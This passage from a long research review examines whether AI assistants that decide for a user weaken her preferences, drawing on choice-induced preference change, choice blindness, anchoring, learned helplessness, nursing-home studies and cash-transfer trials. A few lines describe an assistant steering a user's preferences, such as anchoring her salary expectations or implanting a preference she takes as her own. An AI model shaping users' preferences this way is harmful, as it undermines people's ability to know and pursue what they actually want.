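People who choose the higher print like it more, on average, than people who pass it over, so $G_{\text{high}}$ is larger than $G_{\text{low}}$, and $D$ must lie between them. The gap therefore widens among people who chose the higher print and shrinks or reverses among people who chose the lower one, so both groups seem to have moved towards what they chose. Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated but can be recovered in a particular case.

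The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen prints twice. Half chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before doing the second ranking, and their spread was 2.20 places. The other half had a spread of 1.75 places, which choosing can't have caused because they chose only after the second ranking. In a second study, 100 students expected to take home the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it.

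Only the difference between the groups can be attributed to choosing. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, divides this difference by the typical variation between people. It was about 0.15 in the first study, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.38 in the second, which was borderline statistically significant.

The same flaw affected an experiment on four-year-olds. The children chose between two of three things they seemed to like equally, and then between the one they had rejected and the third. They picked the rejected one only 37% of the time, but this doesn't show that rejecting it made them like it less, because children with fixed tastes would do about the same. If such children prefer an apple to a banana, three rankings of apple, banana and cherry fit that choice. The cherry ranks above the banana in two of them, so the children would pick the banana about a third of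 the time.

### Choices that reveal nothing

Researchers can avoid the flaw by making the choice unrelated to what the person already wanted. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate 80 holiday destinations, then told them that pairs of names would flash on the screen too briefly to see. Only strings of symbols actually appeared. People pressed a button for left or right, then saw which destination they had supposedly chosen, usually from a pair they had rated equally. They then rated these accidental picks higher than before, by about a tenth of a point at most on a six-point scale. Their ratings of the rejected destinations didn't change.

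In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, a computer chose between the destinations and people pressed a button only to show which one it had picked. Their ratings did not change. This is the closest laboratory parallel to Ana watching her assistant choose, and it suggests that she would miss some effect of choosing for herself. But the groups were small and the holidays were hypothetical. The computer also picked at random, whereas Ana's assistant picks based on her tastes, so its choice gives her some reason to think she will like the result.

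Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) found a similar pattern in children and monkeys, who valued an option less after rejecting it in a blind choice, but not when they had no choice. In seven experiments with 189 infants too young to talk, Silver and colleagues (2020), in *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, found that infants who had picked one of two toys later avoided the other. The effect may therefore start before children can talk, which would mean it needs little experience of making decisions. However, Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and Poulsen (2021), in *Does cognitive dissonance depend on self-concept?*, used blind choices and found the effect in two-year-olds but not in one-year-olds.

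In the corrected designs, choosing has a modest but fairly consistent effect on preferences. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) averaged the only four such studies then available and found an effect of d = 0.26. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) averaged 43 studies with 2,191 people and found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that unpublished studies with no effect explained the result. If changes in liking follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that about 66% of people who chose would shift further than the average person who didn't.

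The cause of the change is less clear. Lee and Holyoak (2024) link it to people refining their valuations while they decide. If so, Ana would lose the benefit by skipping the deliberation, even if she still pressed the button. *Spreading of Alternatives Without a Perception of Choice* (2019) reports three studies in which the spread appeared even though people had not chosen and did not believe they had. A similar process of rationalising was enough to produce it. On that account, Ana might warm to the clinic simply by thinking of reasons why the assistant was right. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* also casts doubt on another of dissonance theory's classic methods, in which people write essays against their own views.

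*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), the largest single test, found no effect of choosing on later preferences. Participants chose between gambles for real money. One target gamble paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some people first saw it next to a plainly worse gamble, such as one with the 32% cut to 27%, so they chose the target. Others saw it next to a plainly better one, so they rejected it. Everyone then chose between the target and a new gamble with a smaller top prize but a larger lower prize. Over eight such pairs, people who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 for people who had rejected them. The preregistered analysis covered 586 people.

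This is good evidence that merely picking something doesn't make people want it. It is weaker evidence about hard choices, because someone who takes the gamble with the better odds has nothing to regret and learns nothing about her own tastes. In the formal models, an observer could learn little about a person from easy choices, and here those choices also had little effect on the person. Ana could probably let the assistant make the obvious decisions without losing much of whatever she gains from choosing.

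### Defending a choice one never made

Other experiments changed the outcome of a choice without telling the person. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After the person pointed to one, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one over. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter instead slid over a card hidden behind it, which showed the rejected face. The person picked up the card and explained the choice.

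People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. They noticed no more often when the two faces looked very different. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the choices they had. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, while others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

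The false choice also affected what people chose later. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people the same pairs a second time. When there had been no swap, people chose the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they stuck with their original choice only 56.6% of the time, or 43.8% if they hadn't noticed the swap. The last figure may exaggerate the effect, because people with weak preferences are probably less likely to notice a swap, but the 56.6% covers all swaps, noticed or not.

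To test whether people grew fonder of a face because they had held it and looked at it for longer, the researchers ran a second experiment with 40 more people. Some of them spent ten seconds looking at a face they knew they had rejected, and they repeated their original choice 78% of the time. Among those whom the card trick had misled, the figure was about 62%. Believing that they had chosen the face seems to have mattered, beyond the extra time spent looking at it.

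These results complicate the worry about assistants. If believing you chose something is enough to make you prefer it, Ana could form a firm preference for the clinic without having chosen it, as long as she came to think of it as her own idea. Delegating the choice wouldn't leave her without preferences, but this preference would have come from the assistant's suggestion. Analysts in one trial similarly mistook an AI agent's leanings for their own. Even if Ana sincerely explained why she wanted the clinic, her explanation wouldn't establish where the preference came from.

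People's preferences may shift even when they don't believe they made a choice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compares people who got the kind of support they had picked, from a human or an AI, with people who got the other kind. AI support had an advantage only when people had chosen it, but it shifted their preferences even when they hadn't.

### Noticing without objecting

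Recent experiments cast doubt on how blind people are to the swaps. Johansson and colleagues had cited their own eye-tracking work, in which people's pupils widened only when they reported a swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) found that pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not people reported anything, which suggests that many people notice the swap but hesitate to mention it. Three experiments by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, support this interpretation. People reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable, presumably because it is easier to point out a mistake to someone who keeps making them.

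If people notice the swap and go along with it, the experiments are evidence more of how they express preferences than of how they form them. An observer may still be misled about what they want. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a version of the experiment in which people compared pairs of AI-written texts, as paid raters do when developers train a model on human judgements. Of 50 people who each faced four swaps, 39 let all four pass. Some of them then gave reasons that fitted the text they had originally chosen, so they had kept some memory of it, but a developer would still record the wrong choice. Ana's assistant would make the same mistake if she noticed that it had misunderstood her, found it awkward or tiresome to object, and ate the fish.

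### Arbitrary starting points

Sometimes people have no clear preference before someone suggests a number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Students whose last two digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

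Their prices were arbitrary but orderly, in that people would pay more for the better of two similar products. An economist who saw only this pattern would think they had known what they wanted from the start. This fits Slovic's view that people construct preferences when asked. It also suggests how an assistant could influence Ana without persuading her. If the first job it shows her pays unusually well, she may judge every later salary against that one, and her answers will be consistent enough to look like a settled view.

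Later attempts to reproduce the effect found it weaker or absent. Drew Fudenberg and two colleagues reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had only a very weak effect on what people would pay for ordinary goods, and none on what they would pay for gambles. In 2014, Zacharias Maniadis and colleagues repeated another of the original experiments, in which people put a price on listening to unpleasant noises, and found a weaker effect. The $40 difference for a keyboard is a poor guide to how far a typical suggestion would move Ana. However, people have more reason to follow an assistant's opening suggestion than a social security number, because the suggestion looks like advice.

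### From photographs to lasting values

Most of these experiments took less than an hour and concerned things that people didn't care about much. The few that checked how long the changes last got different results. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reviews one study in which people's new ratings of books held steady for the half hour that researchers tracked them, and another in which changes in people's ratings of jobs had vanished after 90 minutes. Sharot and colleagues followed up their holiday experiment and still found some of the changes up to three years later.

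A value such as Ana's conviction that work should leave her evenings free is harder to change than a rating of Greece, because she has acted on it for years and her children would remind her of it. The corrected free-choice experiments mostly use near ties, where a small push can decide the choice, so they can't show what happens to a firmly held principle. Choice blindness research comes closer to testing this. When researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a Swedish survey on disputed moral questions, people noticed only about half of the reversals. This shows that people will spend a few minutes defending a moral position that isn't theirs, but not that they adopt it.

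Small changes might still add up. Someone who makes a hundred close decisions in favour of keeping her evenings free may come to believe in protecting them partly because she made those decisions, and she may not come to believe it if an assistant makes them for her. No laboratory study has tested this, since it would mean taking close decisions away from people for months and seeing what they cared about afterwards.

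### The Underground strike

Commuters have good reason to find out which route suits them. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed some London Underground stations and forced many commuters to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) used twenty days of travel-card records to compare the routes people took before and after the strike. About one in twenty of the regular commuters affected kept their new route once the strike was over.

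The one in twenty commuters who changed routes had made the same journey many times without finding the route they would come to prefer. Changes were more common in areas where the Underground map distorts distances most, so bad information was part of the problem. Larcom and colleagues argue that the effort of searching doesn't fully explain why people hadn't looked further. Commuters seem to experiment too little. The other nineteen in twenty went back to their old routes, either because those were already the best or because two days was too short to break a habit.

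The study supports using assistants at least as much as it supports unaided choice. Commuters on their own had settled on worse routes, and a good journey planner could have shown them better ones without a strike. But commuters can judge a new route by timing it, whereas Ana can't compare the clinic with the school that way, so even with a very good list she would still need to spend a few days in each.

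## Learned helplessness and experiments on too much help

If an assistant handles nearly everything, its user may lose practice at choosing. She might also come to feel that nothing she does makes a difference, and stop trying. Psychologists have studied this kind of passivity since the 1960s and call it learned helplessness. Much of the early evidence comes from experiments that gave dogs electric shocks, which is very different from having an assistant plan Ana's dinners. But the experiments offer a way to separate the effect of an outcome from the effect of having no control over it.

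### Three groups of dogs

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. They strapped each dog in one group into a hammock, with a panel on either side of its head, and gave it 64 shocks about 90 seconds apart. The dog could end a shock by pressing either panel, and all eight got quicker at it.

Another eight dogs went into the same hammock and also received 64 shocks. Each shock lasted as long as the corresponding one had lasted, on average, for the dogs that could press to end it. Pressing their own panels did nothing, and most of these dogs stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The remaining eight dogs received no shocks in the hammock.

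A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a current ran through the floor. The dog could end it, or avoid it, by jumping to the other side. Each dog had ten trials.

| Experience in the hammock | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks they could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
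| Matched shocks they could not end | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

When the researchers tested the six passive dogs again a week later, five of them still failed every time.

Seligman and Maier's experiment is convincing because two groups of dogs received the same shocks and differed only in whether pressing the panel stopped them. The dogs that could stop the shocks later escaped about as well as dogs that had never been shocked, so pain or exhaustion can't explain why the other group did worse.

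Researchers could test an AI assistant in a similar way. They could let some people steer their weekly menus, serve the same dinners to others who had no say, and then see which group showed more initiative. The matching would be harder because people like different dinners, while every dog wants a shock to stop, so the researchers would have to pair people with similar tastes.

### What counts as control

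Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, give an exact definition of control. An action gives someone control over an outcome if the outcome is more likely, or less likely, when she takes the action than when she doesn't:

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) \neq P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

Suppose Ana enjoys her dinner on 95% of the evenings when she tells the assistant what she wants, and on 95% of the evenings when she says nothing. Her requests then give her no control over whether she enjoys dinner. The better an assistant anticipates her, the closer together these two rates get. But in Maier and Seligman's sense, an outcome is uncontrollable only if nothing the person does would change it, and Ana could still send back a dish she didn't like.

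People can become passive much as the dogs did. Hiroto (1974) exposed students to loud noise. Some could stop it by pressing a button, while others had no way to stop it. In a later task, they could all stop the noise by moving a hand from one side of a box to the other, but most of those who had lacked control put up with it. Students also did worse if Hiroto told them success was a matter of chance.

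Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that unsolvable problems had a similar effect to inescapable noise. People who have been through such experiences can also be slow to notice when their efforts start working. In one experiment that Maier and Seligman review, students solved anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same order. Those who had sat through inescapable noise needed about seven correct answers in a row to spot the pattern, compared with about four for the others. (These figures leave out students who were already depressed.)

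Earlier experience can prevent this passivity. About 150 dogs received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, and a third seemed unaffected. Maier and Seligman suspected that these dogs' lives before the laboratory had protected them. In another experiment, dogs that had first learned to escape in the box did not become passive after inescapable shocks in the hammock, and they pressed the useless panels more than other dogs did. The passivity was also reversible. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) restored passive dogs' ability to escape by repeatedly forcing them to make the movement that ended the shock.

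### The theory turned round

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation of learned helplessness. They had assumed that animals are active until uncontrollable events teach them to be passive. Later work on rats persuaded them that passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity, and that animals instead learn that they have control.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes evidence that shocks cause later passivity by strongly activating cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem that releases serotonin. If a rat can end the shocks by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects the connection and reduces those cells' activity. When researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex, rats learned to turn the wheel just as well but became passive later. Rats that had no control over the shocks later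 escaped normally if researchers had stimulated their prefrontal cortex during the shocks.

So the protection depended on which brain circuits were active while the rats acted, not just on whether the action worked. Nearly all the early work used male rats, and when researchers tested females, control gave no protection. The females turned the wheel as effectively as the males but relied on circuits that support habits and don't track whether an action is producing its result. Suppressing those circuits gave the females the same protection as the males. Baratta and colleagues say that nobody knows whether people show a similar sex difference.

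A rat turning a wheel is very different from a person tapping "approve". Still, these results suggest that Ana could have formal control without benefiting much from it. If she approves the list every Sunday out of habit, her tap decides which applications go out, but she may never notice this.

The new theory also changes what we should expect from help that works. The old theory held that any event could make an animal passive if it happened regardless of what the animal did, and the researchers predicted that free food would have this effect. The new theory attributes passivity to prolonged adversity, so free food should not cause it. The change in the brainstem cells is temporary, which also explains why passivity often wore off within a few days, a result that had puzzled the researchers.

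Too much help might also leave people less able to cope with adversity. Young male rats that had controlled a stressor were still protected 56 days later, as adults. But stimulating the prefrontal cortex protected rats only if they received shocks at the same time, and Baratta and colleagues suggest that a person who experiences only good events may never acquire this protection. If the assistant always deals with Ana's cancelled trains and disputed bills, she could be content for years and then cope badly when it fails. This is untested speculation, and nursing gives Ana plenty of other adversity to practise coping with.

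### When good things arrive regardless

Several teams tested the old prediction about food. Maier and Seligman describe a 1973 experiment by Engberg and colleagues in which some pigeons earned grain by pressing a treadle, others got grain whatever they did, and the rest had little training. All the birds then saw a key light up shortly before grain arrived. The birds that had earned their grain started pecking the key soonest, and the birds fed regardless took the longest. The researchers attributed this to learned laziness.

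Critics pointed out that pigeons tend to peck a lit key before food arrives even when pecking has no effect on the food, so slow pecking may have little to do with effort. The birds fed for free might also have got used to standing by the food hopper. Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck found that earlier training had little effect on how quickly pigeons learned to peck. It affected how much they pecked later, but the pattern suggested that old responses, such as going to the treadle, were interfering with pecking.

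In *Acquisition of a free-operant-appetitive response in pigeons*, Welker (1976) looked for a helplessness-like effect in a task where the birds had to earn their grain. Maier and Seligman report that birds previously fed for free were slower to learn to press a treadle, and that the gap grew when each reward took three presses. This is better evidence that free food can reduce effort, although the birds still learned, unlike two thirds of the shocked dogs.

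The results in people are mixed. Benson and Kennelly (1975), in a thesis also titled *Learned Helplessness*, gave people insoluble problems and told them every attempt was correct. This unearned praise did not produce helplessness, but uncontrollable unpleasant events did. Lamb (1982), in *The Use of Verbal and Concrete Positive Reinforcement to Induce Learned Helplessness*, notes that later studies of unearned rewards reported a helplessness effect.

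Benson and Kennelly's result is also difficult to apply to AI because a person who hears "correct" every time has no reason to suspect that her answers don't matter. She may think she is good at the task. Their study is therefore better evidence about people who believe they are in control than about people who can see that they aren't. Ana could be in either group. If her job applications go well, she may credit her own judgement, or she may notice that they went just as well in the weeks when she didn't read them.

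Animals don't always take the easy option, either. Neuringer (1969), in *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, found that pigeons pecked a disc for grain and rats pressed a lever for pellets even when the same food was freely available. Neuringer concluded that producing food can be its own reward. By the same reasoning, Ana might go on baking bread long after the assistant could order it. But the animals in the experiment could still choose to work for their food. If the assistant has dinner on the table before Ana gets home, she has no chance to cook it, whether or not she would have enjoyed cooking.

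### Two floors of a nursing home

Nursing homes come much closer to comprehensive assistance. Staff cook and clean for residents, and may also dress them and plan their days, even when residents could do some of this themselves. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, Langer and Rodin (1976) suspected that people in such homes declined partly because they had almost nothing to decide.

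The study included 91 residents on two floors of a nursing home in Connecticut. At a meeting on one floor, the administrator stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves. They could choose a plant to look after and decide which night to watch a film. At a meeting on the other floor, the administrator stressed how much the staff would do for the residents. They received a plant that the nurses would water, and the staff told them which night their film was on.

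Three weeks later, nurses' ratings suggested that 93% of the residents given more responsibility had improved, while 71% of the others had got worse. Ten residents from the group given more responsibility entered a competition to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, compared with one from the other group.

These are striking differences for a talk, a plant and a film. But the researchers assigned whole floors to the two conditions, so other differences between the floors, such as a more cheerful nurse on one of them, could have contributed. The study also can't separate the effect of making choices from the effect of having something to look after. World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%.

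Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents given more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 others. The follow-up paper, published in 1977, reported this difference as statistically significant, but a correction the next year said that the calculation was wrong and the difference was only marginally significant. By a standard test, a gap at least this large would arise about 9% of the time even if the talks and plants had no effect. That test assumes the residents' outcomes were independent, although the residents in each group shared a floor and its staff. The result is weak evidence that having more responsibility, such as caring for a plant, helps people live longer.

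### Visits from students

A smaller study by Richard Schulz, also published in 1976, came closer to the design used with dogs. Schulz randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups, and students visited three of the groups over about two months. The first group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. The second had visits on the same pattern and knew when to expect them, but had no say in their timing or length. The third had the same visits unannounced, and the fourth had none.

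Residents who controlled the visits did better on measures of health and activity than those who had surprise visits or none. But so did residents who only knew when to expect the visits. Schulz found no reliable difference between these two groups, though with ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate additional benefit from control. The animal experiments raise the same issue, because a dog that can end a shock also knows when it will end. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype Between Stress-Enhanced Fear Learning and Learned Helplessness*, a 2019 review, cites evidence that unpredictability, rather than lack of control, may cause the later passivity.

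Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study. Those who had benefited from the visits had since declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the others had stayed about the same. This is most likely because the residents had come to count on the visits, which stopped when the study did. Residents on Langer and Rodin's floor, by contrast, could keep making choices after the researchers left. Anyone who runs a trial of an excellent assistant should consider how participants will be affected when the trial ends and they lose the assistant.

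Later nursing-home experiments were small as well. *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, in the World Database of Happiness, describes one with 40 residents in three groups. Some heard a talk about making their own decisions and took charge of a bird feeder outside their window. They had to say when the food was running low, but didn't have to fill the feeder themselves. Ana could similarly decide when something needs doing and have her assistant do it.

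*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence and Self-Esteem* had only 14 people in each group. A study of that size can reliably detect only a very large effect (about d = 1.1). In the corrected psychology experiments, the average effect of choosing something on how much people liked it was 0.40. Studies this small tend to exaggerate any benefit they find, and a null result doesn't rule one out. We can be fairly confident that some residents enjoyed having more say, but much less confident about how much it improved their health.

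### Taking over

In these studies, people with less control also had less to do. Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer tested the effect of help more directly in a 1982 trial, randomly assigning 72 nursing-home residents to three groups. One group practised a simple jigsaw puzzle with someone who helped put in the pieces, another practised with someone who only encouraged them, and the third had no practice sessions. When the residents later did a puzzle alone, the encouraged group had improved and the group given hands-on help had got worse.

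Both practising groups had company and attention, so the trial comes close to isolating the effect of having someone else do the task. It tested only one kind of help, in which the helper did part of the work whether or not the resident needed it. A good helper might instead place one piece and then sit back, or start with the corners and let the resident find the rest.

Julia Leonard and colleagues reported a similar pattern in young children in 2021. Children whose parents tended to take over hard tasks were less persistent. Because parents may step in when a child gives up easily, the researchers also ran experiments in which an adult either took over a hard puzzle or helped but left the child to solve it. Four- and five-year-olds gave up sooner on the next hard task if the adult had taken over. A child may reasonably conclude that the puzzle was too hard for her, or that an adult will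 finish the next one too. Some adults also persist less after help from AI.

Help seems to do harm when it makes a person's own contribution irrelevant, so these studies don't show that people should have less of it. The residents whom Avorn and Langer encouraged also got help, and it made them better at the puzzle. If an assistant asked Ana what had bored her about her last three jobs, and then searched for jobs without it, the assistant would be doing most of the work, but the result would still depend on her answer.

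None of these studies shows what happens to preferences. Most measured effort or health, by counting jumps or puzzle pieces or by asking nurses how alert people seemed. A resident who gives up on a jigsaw may still know what she wants. Langer and Rodin could have tested whether too much help weakens preferences by asking residents on both floors to rank the films, then asking again a week later to see whose rankings held steady. They could also have introduced a new film and recorded who had an opinion about it.

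### Carers who reward dependence

The psychologist Margret Baltes spent years observing what staff did when nursing-home residents washed, dressed or ate. If a resident waited for help, staff usually came quickly and stayed to talk. If she managed by herself, they mostly ignored her. They weren't being unkind, and dressing someone is often faster than waiting for her to do up her own buttons. But residents got more company by doing less. When Baltes and her co-workers trained staff to respond to independence instead, residents did more for themselves.

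Baltes distinguished this from learned helplessness. The dogs became passive because nothing they did had any effect, whereas the residents' passivity was an effective way to gain some control over when they had company, in a place that offered few other ways to get it. Baltes also thought older people could sensibly accept help with some tasks to save their strength for things they cared about more. For example, a woman who lets someone else dress her may have energy left to write to her sister.

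Baltes's research bears more directly than the rest on how people express preferences. Staff who see a resident waiting to be dressed every morning may conclude that she can't dress herself, or doesn't want to, when she actually wants someone to talk to. They could find out by offering to sit with her while she dresses herself.

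## Randomised trials of cash transfers

In the nursing-home studies, residents who had more done for them also had less say, so the effect of help cannot be separated from the effect of losing decisions. Trials of unconditional cash transfers separate the two because recipients get money with no rules on how to spend it or what they must do in return. Researchers choose recipients at random, so later average differences between them and people who were not chosen can be attributed to the money.

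People have long worried that those who get what they need without effort will stop making an effort, and the same worry comes up about AI assistants. If free money makes people passive, an assistant that also takes over their decisions would probably be worse. If it doesn't, an easier life is not enough to cause the harm, and losing the chance to make decisions is a more likely cause.

Suppose Ana got an extra $1,000 a month instead of her assistant. She would still have to decide what to cook and whether to leave the hospital, and she would still control part of her income because she could work an extra shift for extra pay. The assistant provides dinner and a job application but also makes those decisions for her, and cash trials can't test the effect of losing them.

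### Work in poorer countries

Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, combined 115 studies of 72 programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries. Their statistical model allows cash to have a different true effect in each place:

$$\hat{\theta}_n \sim N(\theta_n,\ s_n^2), \qquad \theta_n \sim N(X_n\beta,\ \sigma^2)$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_n$ is the effect researchers measured in programme $n$, $s_n$ is its margin of error, and $\theta_n$ is the true effect. $X_n$ describes the programme, for instance whether it paid monthly or all at once, $\beta$ is how much those features matter, and $\sigma$ is how much true effects vary among programmes with the same features. The model pulls a surprising result from a small trial towards the average for similar programmes, on the assumption that the result is partly luck, and mostly leaves precise results unchanged.

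At the median size of transfer, cash raised the share of people working by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% credible range of 1.7 to 5.2. This is based on only 17 estimates, and two unusually large ones from one Nigerian programme account for part of the increase. Weekly hours worked rose by 0.3, with a range that includes zero. These results are too uncertain to promise that cash gets people working, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that it makes them idle. In a later version with 114 studies, Crosta and colleagues again find a positive effect on labour supply.

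Work may increase because poor people often need money before they can earn any, say for a bus fare or a first crate of tomatoes to sell. Recipients also tended to leave wage jobs and work for themselves. Some may have wanted to do this for years but couldn't afford it, while others may have just seen a better way to make a living. Employment figures don't show which reason applied.

Cash also improved psychological well-being by about 0.1 standard deviations. Nearly all of this came from programmes that were still paying. In those, each $100 a month improved well-being by 1.1 standard deviations, or 0.8 without three extreme estimates from Zambia. At the lower rate, the median payment of $29 a month would improve well-being by about 0.23 standard deviations. The effect of lump sums and finished programmes was close to zero.

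Poor families welcome $29 a month, but they still have plenty to do and decide, so these programmes are far from comprehensive help.

### Knowing the money will keep coming

Ana expects her assistant to keep helping her next year. A trial in rural Kenya comes close to isolating the effect of expecting help to continue. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) covers 295 villages. In 44 of them, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult about $0.75 a day for twelve years. It paid the same daily amount for two years in 80 villages, paid about $500 roughly as a lump sum in 71, and paid nothing in the other 100.

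The researchers surveyed households shortly before the two-year payments ended. By then, adults in all three paid groups had received about the same amount, but only the twelve-year group expected payments to continue beyond the two years.

| Average without payments | Change with twelve-year payments | Change with two-year payments | Change with lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,752 hours worked per household per year | +62 | +110 | +79 |
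| 73 farms and businesses per village | +9.9 | +3.4 | +14.7 |
| Depression score of 16.4 out of 60 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −1.0 |
| Sense-of-control score of 16.75 | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

None of the changes in hours is distinguishable from zero. As in the meta-analysis, people moved from wage jobs to self-employment. Households promised transfers for twelve years did about 100 fewer hours of wage work a year and about 160 more on their own farms and businesses.

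People promised twelve years of payments seem, if anything, to have planned further ahead. Many Kenyans belong to savings clubs whose members pay in regularly and take turns to receive the pot. Compared with households that got nothing, those with the twelve-year promise paid in $192 more a year, and those with two-year payments only $22 more. The twelve-year group may have been saving for something big, such as stock for a shop. They also seem to have started more businesses, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.12).

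The last row of the table is less reassuring, because locus of control fell in the twelve-year group, which was also the group whose depression improved most. Locus of control is how far people believe that they, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them. This is the result in these trials closest to what critics of AI assistants fear, since people felt better but less in control. The evidence is weak, because the fall is significant only at the 10% level and the difference between the twelve-year and two-year groups could easily be chance. Banerjee and colleagues find the fall puzzling. It may also reflect an accurate perception, since a fair part of these people's income now depended on a charity keeping its word, though they kept working and saving.

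The lump-sum group had the biggest economic gains but the smallest improvement in mood. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that these households had taken risks with the money and knew that no more was coming if things went wrong. If so, sparing someone a hard decision can improve her mood, which is another reason not to judge Ana's assistant by how she feels.

J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*, a summary from a research centre specialising in randomised trials, lists life aspirations among the outcomes the Kenyan researchers set out to study. Aspirations would bear directly on preferences, but the two-year results cover mood, satisfaction and sense of control instead. The researchers also randomly encouraged some recipients to plan how they would spend the money, and told them that the charity would ask about those plans later. The two-year results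 don't include the effect of this encouragement. An assistant could encourage Ana to plan in the same way, and tell her that it would ask about her plans later.

### A thousand dollars a month

The largest recent American trial gave people much more money. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month, which raised their household income by about 40%. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, so the results show the effect of an extra $950 a month. The $50 was partly meant to keep people answering surveys, which seems to have worked, as 96% still responded after two and a half years.

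In this trial, recipients did work less. About 59% had a job, compared with 63% of the comparison group, and they worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, or roughly 67 fewer a year. Their partners cut back by about as much. Recipients earned about $1,800 a year less, excluding the payments, and their spells without a job lasted 8.6 months on average, compared with 7.8 in the comparison group.

Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. This will disappoint anyone who hoped the money would lead people to study or spend more time with their children, but their objection is to what the recipients wanted, which may have been rest.

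Most of the drop came from people having no job rather than working shorter weeks, which many low-paid jobs don't offer. Before the payments began, 44% of those with jobs said they would rather work more or fewer hours, so their working hours were already a bad guide to the hours they wanted.

### Smaller payments and older experiments

Other American trials have found no effect on employment. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, $400 a month for less than a year made no detectable difference to employment or hours. Baby's First Years, a trial in four cities that gave low-income mothers either $333 or $20 a month, found no effect on whether they worked. A trial of single payments of $500 or $2,000 also found no effect on employment, though earnings fell slightly.

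These results may not conflict with the larger trial. If the effect on employment grows in proportion to the money, the extra $313 a month in Baby's First Years should lower employment by about 1.4 percentage points, which a trial of ordinary size would probably not detect. Vivalt and colleagues also calculate that earnings fell by a similar amount per dollar received in Baby's First Years as in their own trial.

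*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), by Corinth and Mayhew, counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published employment results, the share with a job rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four of the 30 gave money to 500 people or more, and results from small trials vary widely. A large trial with high response rates and employers' own records deserves more weight than a typical small one.

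*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a review of over 40 pilots by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, reaches the more positive conclusion that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programmes. But the review includes participants' own accounts and pilots without random assignment. Many Americans were also returning to work as the pandemic eased, and some participants would have done so without the cash.

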